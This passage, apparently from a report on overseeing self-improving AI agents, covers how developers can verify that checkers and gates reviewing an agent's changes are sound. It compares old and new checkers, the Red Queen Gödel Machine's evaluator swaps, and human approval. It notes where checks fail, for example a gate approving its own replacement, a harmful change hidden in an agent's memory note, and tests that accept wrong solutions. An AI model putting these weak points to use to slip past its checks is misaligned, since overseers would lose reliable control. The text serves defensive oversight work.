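If the suspect copy is honest, it and A1 carry out the same instructions, so they should translate the same source code identically. A match shows that the suspect copy corresponds to its source code, unless T contains a fault that produces the same hidden change. T can be slow and have unrelated bugs, as long as it translates A's source code correctly. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, though it may have an innocent cause, such as a date stored in the file.

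The method requires little more than a second compiler and a build process that always gives identical output. It does not show that A's source code is good, because any mistake in that code will appear in both copies.

The payroll developers could use this method to confirm that the ordinary code running in their gate matches the code they reviewed. It would not work on a language model that acts as a reviewer, because nobody wrote source code that specifies the model's judgements, and a second model trained separately would have different weights even if neither contained a hidden fault.

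### Old and new checkers on the same cases

When exact comparison is impossible, developers can still run the old and new checkers on the same fixed set of proposed changes. If they instead compared the old checker's record from last year with the new checker's record from this year, they could not tell whether a difference in results came from the checkers or from the proposed changes.

Suppose the developers have 500 past changes and know which were harmful. Both gates judge 450 correctly and 10 incorrectly. They disagree on the other 40, and the new gate is right about 30 of those. If the gates were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance only about once in 900 comparisons. The developers should still examine the 10 cases that only the new gate got wrong. If those cases include payments to strangers, the developers can keep the old gate running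 and require both gates to approve any change that affects payments.

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) shows how much a checker can affect results. It repaired the success checkers of three robot benchmarks, then ran the original and repaired versions on the same recorded attempts. Verdicts changed on all three benchmarks and for nearly every robot controller tested. On one benchmark, a controller's score rose so much more than its rivals' that it ended up close to the leader. The original checker had not counted one recorded attempt as a success because an object was turned by 5°.

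A change that sounds like an improvement can make a checker worse. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a system proposed two more criteria for its own verifier: whether an answer supported its claims or admitted uncertainty, and whether it acknowledged its limitations. On the shared test cases, the average accuracy measure fell from 0.375 with the old version to −0.02 with the new one, so the system kept the old version.

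*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons part of a longer process in which both agents and their evaluators improve. The process is divided into periods, and during each one a single frozen evaluator scores every agent. At the end of a period, a challenger can replace the evaluator only by scoring higher on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as proofs graded by people. After a replacement, the system erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because mixing them with the new ones would combine two standards.

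If every evaluator's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy, a replacement that scores at least as high as the old evaluator can be worse by at most 2η. If η is three percentage points, for example, the true loss is at most six points. The same limit applies to a whole series of replacements if the fixed cases stay the same and each evaluator keeps the score it was adopted with, because the measured accuracy then never falls.

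In coding experiments, one system supplemented the usual tests with a code reviewer that itself improved over time. It produced an agent that passed 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for a system whose evaluation stayed fixed. The tests still gave an independent measure of success.

Iacob and colleagues also found bias in a scientific-paper reviewer from the comparison system, which accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. They rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time, but this training lowered its overall accuracy. Equal acceptance rates are also an imperfect goal, because nobody had established that the two groups of papers were equally good.

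Finding suitable cases is the hardest part of any such comparison. *Veritas* (2026) notes that when an agent writes a new verifier, the attempts the verifier will judge and the correct judgments of them do not exist yet. Past changes may also lack the subtler faults of a more capable agent. Developers can keep the old cases to make comparisons fair and add new ones whose outcomes people or physical measurements have confirmed.

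### What each remedy assumes and costs

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | The core was right from the start, and the agent cannot alter it | People must find and repair its faults, and it gains little from the agent's progress |
| Independent checkers | They rarely miss the same harmful changes | Several checkers to build and run, and more false rejections if all must agree |
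| Old and new checkers on the same frozen changes | Someone knows the right verdicts, and future changes will be similar | A growing collection of cases with confirmed outcomes |
| Higher-level gate | The upper gate is sound, and its rules describe what a good lower gate does | Another gate and another specification |
| Human approval | The reviewer understands the change and sees evidence that the agent did not select | Time, delay and some mistakes |

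A higher-level gate prevents a gate from approving its own replacement, as in Amin's gated tower. But changes to the higher gate also need a check, so the series has to end with a fixed core or a person. The top gate can have a narrower job than the gates below it. For example, it might check only that a new payroll gate still requires a signature for every payment, not whether the gate is good in general.

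Human approval is more practical if people review only changes that affect checking. The payroll company would need ten reviewers to keep up with all its agent's changes, but if only two a week affect the gate, one person can review those in four hours. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends focusing human attention on such cases, including changes to safety-related parts, disagreements between measurements, and irreversible actions.

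The developers must then recognise every change that affects checking. A new batch of test data counts, and so does a new version of the language model if that model also reviews code. In the robot study, the harmful change was a note in the agent's memory. A rule that flagged only edits to the gate's files would miss all three.

Reviewers also make mistakes, even when checking is their main task. *Veritas* reports that a year after reviewers checked a set of 500 coding tasks, 26 of the tasks still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. The payroll developers should therefore record which version of the gate accepted each change. If they later find a fault in a version that accepted 40 changes, they can recheck those 40 and whatever the agent built on them.
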